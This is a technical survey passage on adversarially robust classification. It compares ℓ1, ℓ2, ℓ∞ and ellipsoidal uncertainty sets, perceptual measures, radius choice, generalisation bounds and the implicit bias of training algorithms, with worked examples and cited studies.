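Every split of w into u and v gives an upper bound, because u·δ is at most ε‖u‖₂ and v·δ is at most c‖v‖₁. By convex duality, the smallest of these bounds equals the maximum. The training problem stays convex, but the set now has flat faces, so some of the kinks return.

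Capping the change to each value can remove conspicuous changes without weakening an attack much. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) found that, for ℓ1 budgets on photographs, such a cap more than halved two learned measures of visual difference, while the attack succeeded almost as often as before. An ℓ2 ball also permits concentrated changes, so a cap may help there too, but the experiment did not test that case.

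### The choice of units

A ball of radius 1 treats a change of 1 as equally large in every feature, whatever the feature measures. Suppose a classifier sorts parcels by mass and length, both recorded as differences from the average parcel. The training set has one positive example, 2 kg heavier and 1 m longer than average, and one negative example, 2 kg lighter and 1 m shorter. In kilograms and metres these are the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) from the earlier example. In kilograms and centimetres they are (2, 100) and (−2, −100).

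The next table gives the most robust rule for each set. Both columns express length in metres so that they can be compared. Each rule classifies a parcel as positive if its expression is above zero.

| Uncertainty set | Trained in metres | Trained in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | mass + length | mass + 100 × length |
| ℓ2 ball | 2 × mass + length | 2 × mass + 10,000 × length |
| ℓ∞ ball | mass | length |
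| Ellipsoid with tolerances of 1 kg and 0.5 m | 2 × mass + 4 × length | 2 × mass + 4 × length |

A parcel that is 1 kg lighter and 10 cm longer than average is negative under the first ℓ2 rule and positive under the second, because changing the unit of length changes the ball. A radius of 1 allows an error of 1 m in the length if lengths are in metres, but only 1 cm if they are in centimetres. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls have the same weakness, so this is an argument against using any of the three without first choosing a scale for each feature.

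The ellipsoid in the last row fixes the scale explicitly. It consists of all changes with

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le\varepsilon^2,$$

where Σ is a positive definite matrix and the square root of the left side is the *Mahalanobis norm* of δ. If Σ is diagonal, each diagonal entry is the square of one feature's tolerance. Writing δ = Σ^{1/2}u turns the ellipsoid into a Euclidean ball for u, and the largest drop in the margin becomes

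$$\varepsilon\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}w\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

The gradient of √(wᵀΣw) is Σw/√(wᵀΣw), which exists everywhere except at w = 0, as for the ordinary ball. For the two parcels, the most robust weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the positive example. In metres, this gives (2/1, 1/0.25) = (2, 4). In centimetres, the second tolerance is 50 and the weights are (2, 100/2500) = (2, 0.04). This is the same rule after converting the units.

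The off-diagonal entries of Σ describe correlated errors. Suppose two thermometers each have an error variance of 1 and share most of their calibration error, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. At ε = 1, a classifier that adds the two readings can lose 1.95 from its margin, while one that subtracts them can lose only 0.45, because the shared error cancels. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks in such norms because the matrix separates the attack's effects on different features.

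Many practitioners already use an ellipsoid implicitly. Xu and colleagues point out that rescaling features to equal variance, a common step before training, amounts to assuming that the noise is ellipsoidal in the original units. This is a sensible default, but a feature's variance across the data is not the same as its measurement error. Parcels may differ in mass by several kilograms while the scale that weighs them is accurate to ten grams. Rescaling by the variance would then protect the classifier against errors much larger than any the scale makes.

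### Disturbances with a known shape

If something is known about the disturbance, it may point to a particular set.

| Disturbance | Matching set | Largest drop in a linear classifier's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor errs by at most its own tolerance | box | sum of tolerance × absolute weight |
| Someone edits at most t yes/no fields | all changes to at most t fields | at most the sum of the t largest absolute weights |
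| Noise has total energy of at most E | ℓ2 ball of radius √E | √E × length of w |
| Measurement errors are correlated | ellipsoid | ε√(wᵀΣw) |

The ℓ2 ball is exactly right in the third case, because the energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values. Rotating the coordinates also leaves the ball unchanged, an advantage the other two balls lack. For example, a sound recording has the same energy whether we describe it by its samples or by its suitably scaled frequency coefficients, so the ball is the same set in both descriptions.

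The ball fits sensors less well. Suppose ten sensors each have a tolerance of 1. A ball that covers every allowed combination of errors needs a radius of √10, about 3.2. A classifier that uses a single sensor with weight 1 can lose at most 1 from its margin, but the ball allows a loss of about 3.2. A box, however, allows all ten sensors to err by the full tolerance in the worst direction at once, which is unlikely if their errors are independent. An ellipsoid can therefore be more realistic even when the manufacturer states a separate tolerance for each sensor.

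The mismatch is largest for edited fields. Suppose a classifier has 200 yes/no fields, each with a weight of 1, and an attacker can change four of them. The margin falls by at most 4. Four changes have an ℓ2 length of 2, so the smallest ℓ2 ball that covers them has radius 2, and the largest drop within that ball is 2 × √200, about 28. Reaching that drop requires changing all 200 fields by about 0.14 each, which is impossible for yes/no fields. The ℓ1 ball of radius 4 gives the correct answer of 4.

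### Data that cannot be negative

Prices, concentrations and word counts cannot be negative, but a large ball or ellipsoid around such data includes negative values. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* that this can leave a robust problem with no solution. An ellipsoid with the origin in its interior also contains points whose entries are all negative, so no plan can meet a requirement for a positive total from these quantities at every point in the set. Training with the hinge loss would still have a solution, but it would protect the classifier against inputs that cannot exist.

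Their alternative measures change by ratios. For each feature, let z be the altered value divided by the original one. The cost of the change is

$$g(z)=z-\ln z-1,$$

which is zero at z = 1 and grows without limit as z approaches either zero or infinity. The set contains all changes whose costs, after weighting by a matrix A and combining in a norm, come to at most τ. With one feature, A = 1 and τ = 1, z can lie between about 0.16 and 3.15. An original value of 10 can therefore fall to 1.6 or rise to 31.5. A symmetric interval that reached as high would extend down to −11.5.

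The set is convex, and Tanaka and colleagues derive a convex reformulation for constraints such as those of a support vector machine. Unlike with the norm balls, the drop in the margin depends on the example, so no single penalty on w can reproduce it. With a weight of 1 and an original value of 10, the margin can drop by about 8.4 for a positive example and about 21.5 for a negative one, because values can rise further than they can fall.

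Tanaka and colleagues trained on 50 wine-quality examples and tested on 50 others. They dropped the usual penalty on the weights and varied τ instead. Test accuracy changed with τ much as it does in an ordinary support vector machine when the penalty grows stronger. So the set can act as a regulariser, but the comparison does not show that it gives better predictions than an ellipsoid would. The logarithms also make the problem harder to solve, and Tanaka and colleagues leave specialised algorithms to future work.

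### What people notice in an image

For images, the usual justification for a small ball is that changes within it are too faint to matter to a person. This assumes both that images close together in the norm look alike and that images that look alike are close together in the norm.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give evidence that images can look alike despite a large ℓp distance and look different despite a small one. Slight rotations and shifts of 32×32 images hardly alter their appearance, but in two examples they produced ℓ2 distances of at least 15.83, more than thirty times the common radius of 0.5. The study also asked 399 people, split into three groups, to label small images that were unaltered, altered to fool a neural network, or altered to fool both the network and people. In the last group,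 altering about 4 per cent of the pixels in handwritten digits reduced people's accuracy to 3 per cent.

The second finding is less damaging at small radii. That digit experiment limited the number of changed pixels, not the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The ℓ2 example that Suggala and colleagues reproduce from the same work has a radius of 6, twelve times the usual radius. Sharif and colleagues stress that their results show only that the norms and thresholds in use do not rule out visible changes, not that earlier attacks were visible.

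Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a change to an image must be before people notice it. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until they could just notice it. The ten kinds of change included scattered dots, rectangles and two standard attacks. The analysis used the 42 of 68 participants who passed all the attention checks. If a norm matched perception, all just-noticeable changes to the same image would have about the same size in that norm. They did not, as these median sizes in brightness steps show.

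| Norm | Image | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | panda | 8,928 (96 scattered pixels) | 1,068,581 (fast gradient sign attack) |
| ℓ2 | macaw | 1,049 (multi-step gradient attack) | 4,402 (equal change to every value) |
| ℓ∞ | cat | 12 (block of 101×101 pixels) | 35 (block of 8×12 pixels) |

The rows use different images and changes, so they cannot be used to rank the norms. Another comparison shows a weakness of every ℓp norm. People noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a median of 37 steps, but a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62. An ℓp norm ignores where a change occurs, so it gives both changes the same size when they have the same strength.

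Of the measures that Sen and colleagues compared, the ℓ3 norm came closest to a constant threshold, though its values still varied a lot. An ℓ3 ball would keep some of the ℓ2 ball's convenience because it has no flat faces and its dual norm, ℓ3/2, has a gradient everywhere except at zero. However, that gradient changes very quickly where a weight is close to zero.

Other work also indicates that pixel norms are poor guides to appearance. For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected people's ratings of altered images. They found that ℓp norms do not correlate with human judgement, and tested fifteen possible replacements. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes the relationship between the norms and perception as not straightforward.

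People can notice changes at the usual ℓ∞ radius too. In a survey reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), people almost always missed the smallest changes, of 1/255, but noticed changes of 4/255 and 8/255 fairly often. The same radius can distort some images much more than others. In *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average LPIPS, a learned distance between images, was 0.09 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07. At 32/255, the average was 0.40.

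LPIPS can also define the uncertainty set itself. In a study with human participants, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS distance correlated well with how often people noticed a change, across several types of attack. Sen and colleagues had rejected a different network-based distance, but they used a stricter test that required the same threshold for every kind of change. The mathematics of the earlier sections does not apply to a perceptual set, because LPIPS distance depends on the image as well as the change, and the set need not be convex. There is therefore no dual norm, and even a linear classifier has no simple formula for its robust loss.

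The perturbations in an uncertainty set have to preserve the correct label, but they need not be invisible, and many visible changes, such as a sticker on a road sign, preserve the label. The ℓ2 norm's failure to predict what people notice matters most when an attack has to go unnoticed.

### How large should the radius be?

Measurement error sets a minimum for the ball's radius. If each of d features has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the squared length of the error vector, divided by σ², follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. A ball whose radius is σ times the square root of that distribution's 95 per cent point therefore contains the error 95 per cent of the time.

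| What the radius achieves with 95% probability | 10 features | 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| The ℓ2 ball contains the error | 4.3σ | 56.6σ |
| The ℓ∞ ball contains the error | 2.8σ | 4.3σ |
| One linear prediction survives the error (ℓ2 distance to the boundary) | 1.6σ | 1.6σ |

The third row is much smaller because random noise rarely points towards the boundary. Only the component of the noise along w affects the score, and its standard deviation is σ in any number of dimensions. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove that when random noise has a fixed length, a linear classifier tolerates a length greater than that of the worst-case change by a factor proportional to √d. A radius that contains all likely noise is therefore far too cautious for a linear classifier if nobody chooses the noise to do harm.

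Tanaka and colleagues give a similar chi-square rule for their positive-valued set, assuming independent lognormal data. They also suggest choosing the smallest τ for which the set contains all the observed data, or choosing τ to limit how far the worst case can fall. With one feature and A = 1, τ must be at most g(0.5), about 0.19, to keep the worst case from falling below half the original value. The rule based on observed data doesn't assume a distribution, but a single outlier can enlarge the set, and adding data can never shrink it.

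If the attacker is deliberate, the radius can represent a budget. If changing feature j by one unit costs cⱼ and the attacker can spend B, the set is a stretched ℓ1 ball, and the margin falls by at most B times the largest value of |wⱼ|/cⱼ. Suppose a spammer can spend 4, a word with weight 3 costs 1 per unit of change, and a link with weight 10 costs 5. The best attack changes only the word and lowers the score by 12, even though the link has the larger weight. If costs rise with the square of the change, the set is an ellipsoid, and the spammer would change both features and lower the score by √(4 × (9/1 + 100/5)), about 10.8. The Euclidean model therefore suits attackers who find each further change to the same feature harder than the last.

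The distance between the classes sets a maximum. If a linear classifier labels every example correctly and the classes are equally large, the average margin is half of w·(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Dividing by the dual norm of w gives

$$\text{average distance to the boundary}\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\| .$$

At any larger radius, an attacker can change the prediction for at least one example. With the logistic loss, this is also the radius at which training returned zero weights.

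Fawzi and colleagues derive a limit of this kind for the ℓ2 norm and show that it can reflect the classifier more than the task. In their example, each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes only by total brightness. For 5×5 images whose pixels are 0.02 brighter in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, no perfect linear classifier has an average ℓ2 distance to its decision boundary above 0.1. A quadratic classifier can recognise the direction of the line, so an attacker has to alter the image visibly to fool it.

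Suggala and colleagues prove that, for classifiers of any shape, robust training need not reduce ordinary accuracy if some Bayes classifier never changes its answer within ε of a possible input. If none does, training with enough weight on the robust loss produces a less accurate classifier. They illustrate this with two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), where the more common label in each square has a probability of 70 per cent. Each square is 1 unit from the line midway between them. Linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes kept the lowest possible error rate, 30 per cent, up to ε = 1, but could exceed it at larger ε.

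In that example the limit is 1 in all three norms, because the shortest way to the line changes only one feature. For the two parcels in kilograms and metres, the largest usable radius ranges from 2 in ℓ∞ to 3 in ℓ1, so the limit must be measured in the same norm as the set. The limit is harder to find for image data. According to Suggala and colleagues, the user studies of Sharif and colleagues suggest that an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, about 25/255, is already too large for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs, but it remains unclear whether the usual smaller radii are safe. If the minimum radius set by measurement error exceeds the maximum set by the distance between classes, no radius meets both requirements, and the remedy is better measurements or more informative features.

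## How do the regulariser, the training algorithm and the amount of data change the result?

With unlimited data, the uncertainty set and the data distribution together determine the best linear rule, as in the Gaussian example. When a finite training set has more features than examples, many hyperplanes usually keep every perturbed training point on the correct side. Scaling up the weights of any of these hyperplanes enlarges its robust margins and can bring the robust training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss alone does not determine which one is chosen. The choice depends on the regulariser, if there is one, or on the path that the training algorithm takes from its starting point.

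The choice matters because robust classifiers often do much worse on new data than on their training data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the example of a network that reaches about 96 per cent robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47 per cent on test images.

### A bound with two terms

Generalisation bounds limit how far the test error can exceed the training error. The usual ones for robust linear classifiers rely on the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. For each training example, draw a random sign σᵢ. Then find the classifier in the class whose scores agree best with these signs, and average over all draws:

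$$R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\max_w\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\Big].$$

An attack lowers every margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖\*, which adds −ε‖w‖\* Σσᵢ to the sum. A sum of n random signs has a typical size of √n, and it helps the fit only when it is negative, which accounts for half of its average size. The complexity under attack is therefore at most

$$R_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ R+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}\,\max_w\|w\|_* .$$

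With probability at least 1 − p, the robust test error is at most the share of training examples with a robust margin below 1, plus 2R_rob, plus 3√(ln(2/p)/2n). Ordinary training has the same bound with R in place of R_rob, so robustness adds a term that grows with ε times the dual norm. Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of this form for a wide family of regularisers and conclude that regularisers that keep the dual norm small should help more as ε grows.

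### The dimension factor for ℓ∞ sets

Suppose training keeps the ordinary length of w below some limit W. The dual norm is then at most W for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sets, but for the ℓ∞ set it can be as large as √d W. Yin and colleagues derive the extra term for ℓ∞ attacks when training limits any ℓp norm of the weights. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

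| Norm of w that training keeps below W | Dimension factor | Factor for 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | √d | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | d | 3,072 |

The complexity also has a proven lower bound with the same dependence on d, so a better proof could not remove the factor. With a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, the number of training examples has to grow in proportion to the number of features to keep the extra term constant. A limit on the ℓ1 norm removes the factor, but the limit itself, W, may have to grow with d. If an accurate rule needs equal weights on all d features, its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm, so W has to be √d times as large.

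Yin and colleagues tested both predictions with linear classifiers on MNIST. They trained on only 1,000 images, to make the difference between training and test error visible, and repeated each setting ten times. Stronger ℓ1 penalties reduced the difference. However, a strong penalty can also do this by making the classifier fit its training data worse, which weakens the evidence.

One experiment tested the effect of dimension by shrinking the 784-pixel images to 196 pixels and enlarging them to 3,136, keeping the ℓ2 length of each image the same. The gap grew with the number of pixels. When each pixel of value a becomes four pixels of value a/2, an equivalent classifier of the same ℓ2 length replaces each weight with four weights of half the size. Its scores do not change, but the sum of its absolute weights doubles, so an ℓ∞ attack of the same radius can shift the score twice as far. The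 experiment reproduces the √d factor directly, although it also makes the task harder.

### Matching the regulariser to the set and the data

The bound seems to recommend penalising the dual norm, which for ℓ∞ sets means the ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, show that this depends on the data as well. Suppose a rule w⋆ labels every possible input correctly under every allowed ℓ∞ change, and training finds a robust rule whose norm is no larger than that of w⋆. Apart from a shared factor of 1/(2√n) and a shared remainder, their bounds on the robust test error are

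$$\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\|w_\star\|_1\sqrt{2\ln 2d}+\varepsilon\|w_\star\|_1\quad(\ell_1),\qquad \max_i\|x_i\|_2\|w_\star\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w_\star\|_2\quad(\ell_2).$$

The table gives their values for 512 features. Here, a sparse vector has four non-zero entries, a dense one has 512, and every non-zero entry is 1 or −1.

| True weights | Inputs | Bound with ℓ1 regulariser | Bound with ℓ2 regulariser |
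|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | dense | 15 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
| sparse | sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |
| dense | sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |
| dense | dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |

If the true rule is sparse and the inputs are dense, the ℓ1 regulariser has a smaller upper bound on error than the ℓ2 regulariser, even without an attack. If both the rule and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ1 bound is smaller only when the attack radius ε is above about 0.26. If the true weights are dense, the ℓ2 regulariser has the smaller bound at every radius, even though the attack is ℓ∞. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

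Vilucchio and colleagues calculate the errors themselves. In their model, the features are independent standard Gaussian variables, and a linear rule, possibly with noise, assigns the labels. The number of examples n and the number of features d tend to infinity with n/d fixed. Training minimises the robust loss plus a penalty λΣ|wⱼ|^r, so r = 1 penalises the ℓ1 norm and r = 2 the squared ℓ2 norm. In this limit the errors depend on only three numbers, which a small system of equations determines: the overlap of the learned weights with the true ones, the average squared weight, and the average of |wⱼ| raised to the power that defines the dual norm. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the predictions.

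For ℓ∞ changes with ε = 0.2, they compared penalties with r = 1, 2 and 3, choosing the best λ for each. (Their formulas scale the radius by √d, so with 1,000 features each feature can change by up to about 0.006.) When data were scarce, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error because its *boundary error* was lower. This is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until an attacker changes them. As n/d tends to zero, the boundary error vanishes for r = 1 but not for the other penalties. In that limit the classifier has learned almost nothing and is right about half the time, so the ℓ1 penalty only prevents an attack from making a poor classifier worse. More usefully, the ℓ1 penalty also beat the ℓ2 penalty across a region of large ε and small n/d.

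Vilucchio and colleagues then fixed n/d at 1 and varied both r and ε. Without an attack, r = 2 was best, as expected for Gaussian data. As ε grew, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1. At intermediate radii a value between them did better than either, so switching straight from an ℓ2 to an ℓ1 penalty is not the best response to weak ℓ∞ attacks. For ellipsoidal sets, too, penalising the dual norm gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with ε.

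An outer penalty on the dual norm helps even though the robust loss already contains that norm, because the inner penalty fades for examples with large margins and the outer penalty does not. With few data, a classifier can give every training example a large margin, so the inner penalty can fade across the whole training set.

Later work extends the case for the dual norm to attackers who must leave the true score unchanged. In their 2026 paper, Vilucchio and colleagues show that for Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, such an attacker with radius ε causes exactly as many errors as an unrestricted one with radius ρε, where

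$$\rho=\frac{\min_\nu\|w-\nu w_\star\|_*}{\|w\|_*}\ \le\ 1 .$$

In the earlier example, with true weights (2, 1) and learned weights (1, 0), ρ is 0.5 under ℓ∞ changes, so requiring the label to stay the same halves the attacker's effective radius.

### Algorithms that choose a norm by themselves

Many practitioners add no penalty, so the training algorithm determines which of the many separating rules they get. Its tendency to select certain rules is called its *implicit bias*, and this bias has an exact form for steepest descent algorithms. Each of these algorithms takes the step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest, but they measure size in different norms. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm. Sign descent uses the ℓ∞ norm, so it moves every weight by the same amount. Coordinate descent uses the ℓ1 norm, so it changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

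Faghri and colleagues build on a theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues about ordinary training on separable data. Each training algorithm has an associated norm, and as training continues, the smallest margin divided by that norm of w tends to its largest possible value. For a given smallest margin, the most robust linear rule for an uncertainty set is the one whose w has the smallest dual norm. Each algorithm therefore converges to the linear rule most robust to perturbations measured in the dual of its associated norm, even though it trains on no adversarial examples.

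| Algorithm | Norm of w that it keeps small | Set against which the rule is most robust |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | largest absolute weight | ℓ1 |
| Gradient descent | length | ℓ2 |
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute weights | ℓ∞ |

In the two-point example from earlier, this happens from the first step. With a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1), the loss always falls fastest along (2, 1). Starting from zero, sign descent therefore moves along (1, 1), gradient descent along (2, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). These directions give the most robust rules for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets, respectively.

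The theorem assumes the exponential loss, sufficiently small steps and unlimited training time. It also leaves out the offset b, which Faghri and colleagues handle by adding a constant feature or centring the data. The distance being maximised is from the boundary to the training points, so with few examples, new inputs may lie much closer to the boundary.

### When the algorithm and the set do not match

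Tsilivis and colleagues extend the theorem to adversarial training, in the limit of very small steps. If some linear rule can separate the perturbed training points, the weights tend in direction to the solution of

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_{\text{alg}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where ‖w‖_alg is the algorithm's own norm and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the set. If the two norms coincide, as they do for gradient descent and an ℓ2 set, adversarial training does not change the final direction at all. A direction whose smallest margin per unit of norm is γ has to reach a norm of 1/(γ − ε) to meet the constraints, so the direction with the largest γ wins at every ε.

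If the training algorithm and the uncertainty set favour different norms of w, the result is a compromise. Gradient descent under ℓ∞ perturbations gives the w with the smallest ‖w‖₂ that classifies every perturbed point with a margin of at least 1. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the same rule minimises ‖w‖₂ plus a multiple of ‖w‖₁ among rules with ordinary margins of at least 1, and that the multiple grows with ε. In the two-point example, the solution is proportional to (2 − ε, 1 − ε) until ε reaches 1, when the second weight becomes zero.

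| ℓ∞ radius in training | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent | ℓ∞ radius that the gradient descent rule withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (6, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.86 |
| 1.2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |

All four rules in the gradient descent column withstand perturbations up to their training radius, so the robust training loss tends to zero in every row. They differ in how much larger a perturbation they can withstand, and so in how they classify new inputs. At the largest radius that any linear rule can withstand, every algorithm ends at the same rule, so the implicit bias no longer affects the result.

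Tsilivis and colleagues measured how much a mismatch harms performance on synthetic data with 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. With dense weights and dense inputs, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In ℓ∞ adversarial training on few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The bounds in the earlier table did not predict this difference, so they are too loose to rank regularisers reliably. They did correctly predict that coordinate descent would have no advantage with dense weights and very sparse inputs, even under attack. Coordinate descent's average lead over gradient descent grew as ε rose from zero to a quarter of the largest possible radius, then shrank at larger radii.

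### How slowly the direction settles

These rules describe training that never stops. Feng and Paudice proved in 2026 how quickly gradient descent approaches the mixed rule for the logistic loss and ℓ∞ changes. After t steps, the distance between the direction of w and its limit is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}.$$

The proof splits w into a part along the limiting direction and a part at right angles to it. The first grows at least as fast as ln t, while the second grows no faster than ln ln t, so the second shrinks relative to the first. The result holds for every constant step size. The earlier proof by Li, Fang and colleagues gave the slower rate 1/√(ln t).

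Feng and Paudice also show that the new rate cannot be improved. They use two positive examples at (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) and a radius of 1/4. The learned rule converges to (1, 0), and its distance from that limit after t steps, divided by ln ln t / ln t, tends to 1. By this formula, the boundary would still be about 11 degrees off after a million steps and 8 degrees off after a billion. The robust loss falls at a rate of about 1/t, so it can look negligible long before the rule has settled. In practice, the rule therefore also depends on when training stops.

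### Mini-batches and momentum

The theorems so far assume that every step uses the whole training set, but most training uses small random batches. This does little harm to plain gradient descent with small steps, because the batch gradients add up to roughly the full gradient. Adding up the signs of the batch gradients, however, can give the wrong direction. If three examples push a weight by +3, −1 and −1, their average push is positive, but two of the three single-example sign steps are negative.

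*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) works out the consequences for ordinary training of linear classifiers with normalised steps.

- Without momentum, they can guarantee that training separates the data only if each step uses the full training set, and they construct a data set on which smaller batches fail.
- Momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, restores convergence to a rule whose margin is close to the largest possible. The shortfall vanishes as the batches grow or as the average reaches further back.
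- Variance reduction, which corrects each batch with a full gradient computed once per pass through the data, restores the exact full-batch rule for any batch size, but more slowly.
- With one example per step and no momentum, the algorithm can converge to a fundamentally different rule.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in linear logistic regression Adam, the standard optimiser for large models, tends to the same kind of rule as sign descent. A linear classifier trained with Adam would therefore favour robustness to ℓ1 perturbations, the worst match for an ℓ∞ attack. None of these results covers adversarial training with mini-batches, so how batch size affects the mixed rule remains an open question.

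### From weights to parameters

In a neural network, the algorithm's preference applies to the parameters, and the architecture determines what that implies for the function the network computes, even when that function is linear. Tsilivis and colleagues study a "diagonal" linear network that writes each weight as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and trains u and v. For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. Keeping the parameters small therefore keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, which gives gradient descent the same preference as coordinate descent. In simulations this removed much of the disadvantage under ℓ∞ attacks. The proof guarantees only a stationary point of the non-convex problem in u and v, so the learned rule need not have the smallest possible sum. Faghri and colleagues find that gradient descent in linear convolutional networks favours weights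 with few frequencies, which protects against perturbations whose size is limited at each frequency.

In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) analyse ordinary training of deep diagonal networks by sign descent. They find that depth also changes the course of training and how sparse the learned weights become, whereas the margin theory predicts a rule that does not depend on depth. The algorithm's norm alone is therefore not enough to predict the rule.

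For nonlinear networks, the best general results concern *homogeneous* ones, in which scaling all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once gradient descent with very small steps classifies every training point correctly, the direction of its parameter vector converges to that of a stationary point of a constrained problem, which is to minimise the parameters' ℓ2 norm while keeping every margin at least 1. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reports that Gronich and Vardi proved similar results for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimiser, with a different norm for each. However, a small parameter norm does not guarantee that inputs lie far from the decision boundary, and other researchers have constructed cases in which the network at the stationary point is provably less robust than it could be.

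Even when a training algorithm is biased towards the right boundary, it can take too long to get close to it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies ordinary training of a network with two neurons on two points, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but for almost every starting point the remaining error after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. The three norms are identical when there is only one feature, so the example is about speed, not the choice of set.

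Experiments on real images give no simple rule for matching an algorithm to an uncertainty set. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s in small subsets of MNIST. In ordinary training, gradient descent and sign descent did about equally well. In adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, both classified every perturbed training image correctly, but sign descent's robust accuracy on test images was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. For a linear classifier, sign descent would have been a poorer match for the ℓ∞ set than gradient descent. With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead grew as the training set shrank and the radius increased.

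## What does the choice of norm do when training a neural network?

The exact results for linear classifiers depend on a score that changes at the same rate everywhere. A neural network's score changes at different rates for different inputs, so its robust loss has no simple formula. But a smooth network is nearly linear close to any one input, so for a small ball we can still use the dual norm, applied to the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of to the weights.

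### A small ball penalises the input gradient

Fix the network and the label, and let L(x) be the loss at input x. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the input, so each entry of g gives the rate at which the loss rises with one feature. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately L(x) + g·δ. The largest value of g·δ over a ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm of g, and so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\ \approx\ L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_* .$$

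The term added to the loss is ε times a norm of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. That norm is the largest absolute entry for the ℓ1 set, the Euclidean length for the ℓ2 set and the sum of the absolute entries for the ℓ∞ set. Training against small ℓ∞ changes therefore favours networks whose loss responds to few features at a given input, while ℓ1 training favours networks whose loss responds evenly across features. Unlike a linear classifier, which uses the same weights for every image, a network can rely on different pixels for different images because its gradient changes with the input.

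The approximation can be poor even for a linear classifier, because the logistic loss is curved. In the earlier example with ε‖w‖\* = 5, the approximation predicts a rise in loss of 4.40 at a margin of −2, where the true rise is 4.87. At a margin of 6, it predicts 0.012, but the true rise is 0.31. The loss is almost flat at a confidently classified example, but the attack moves the example to a point where the loss is much steeper.

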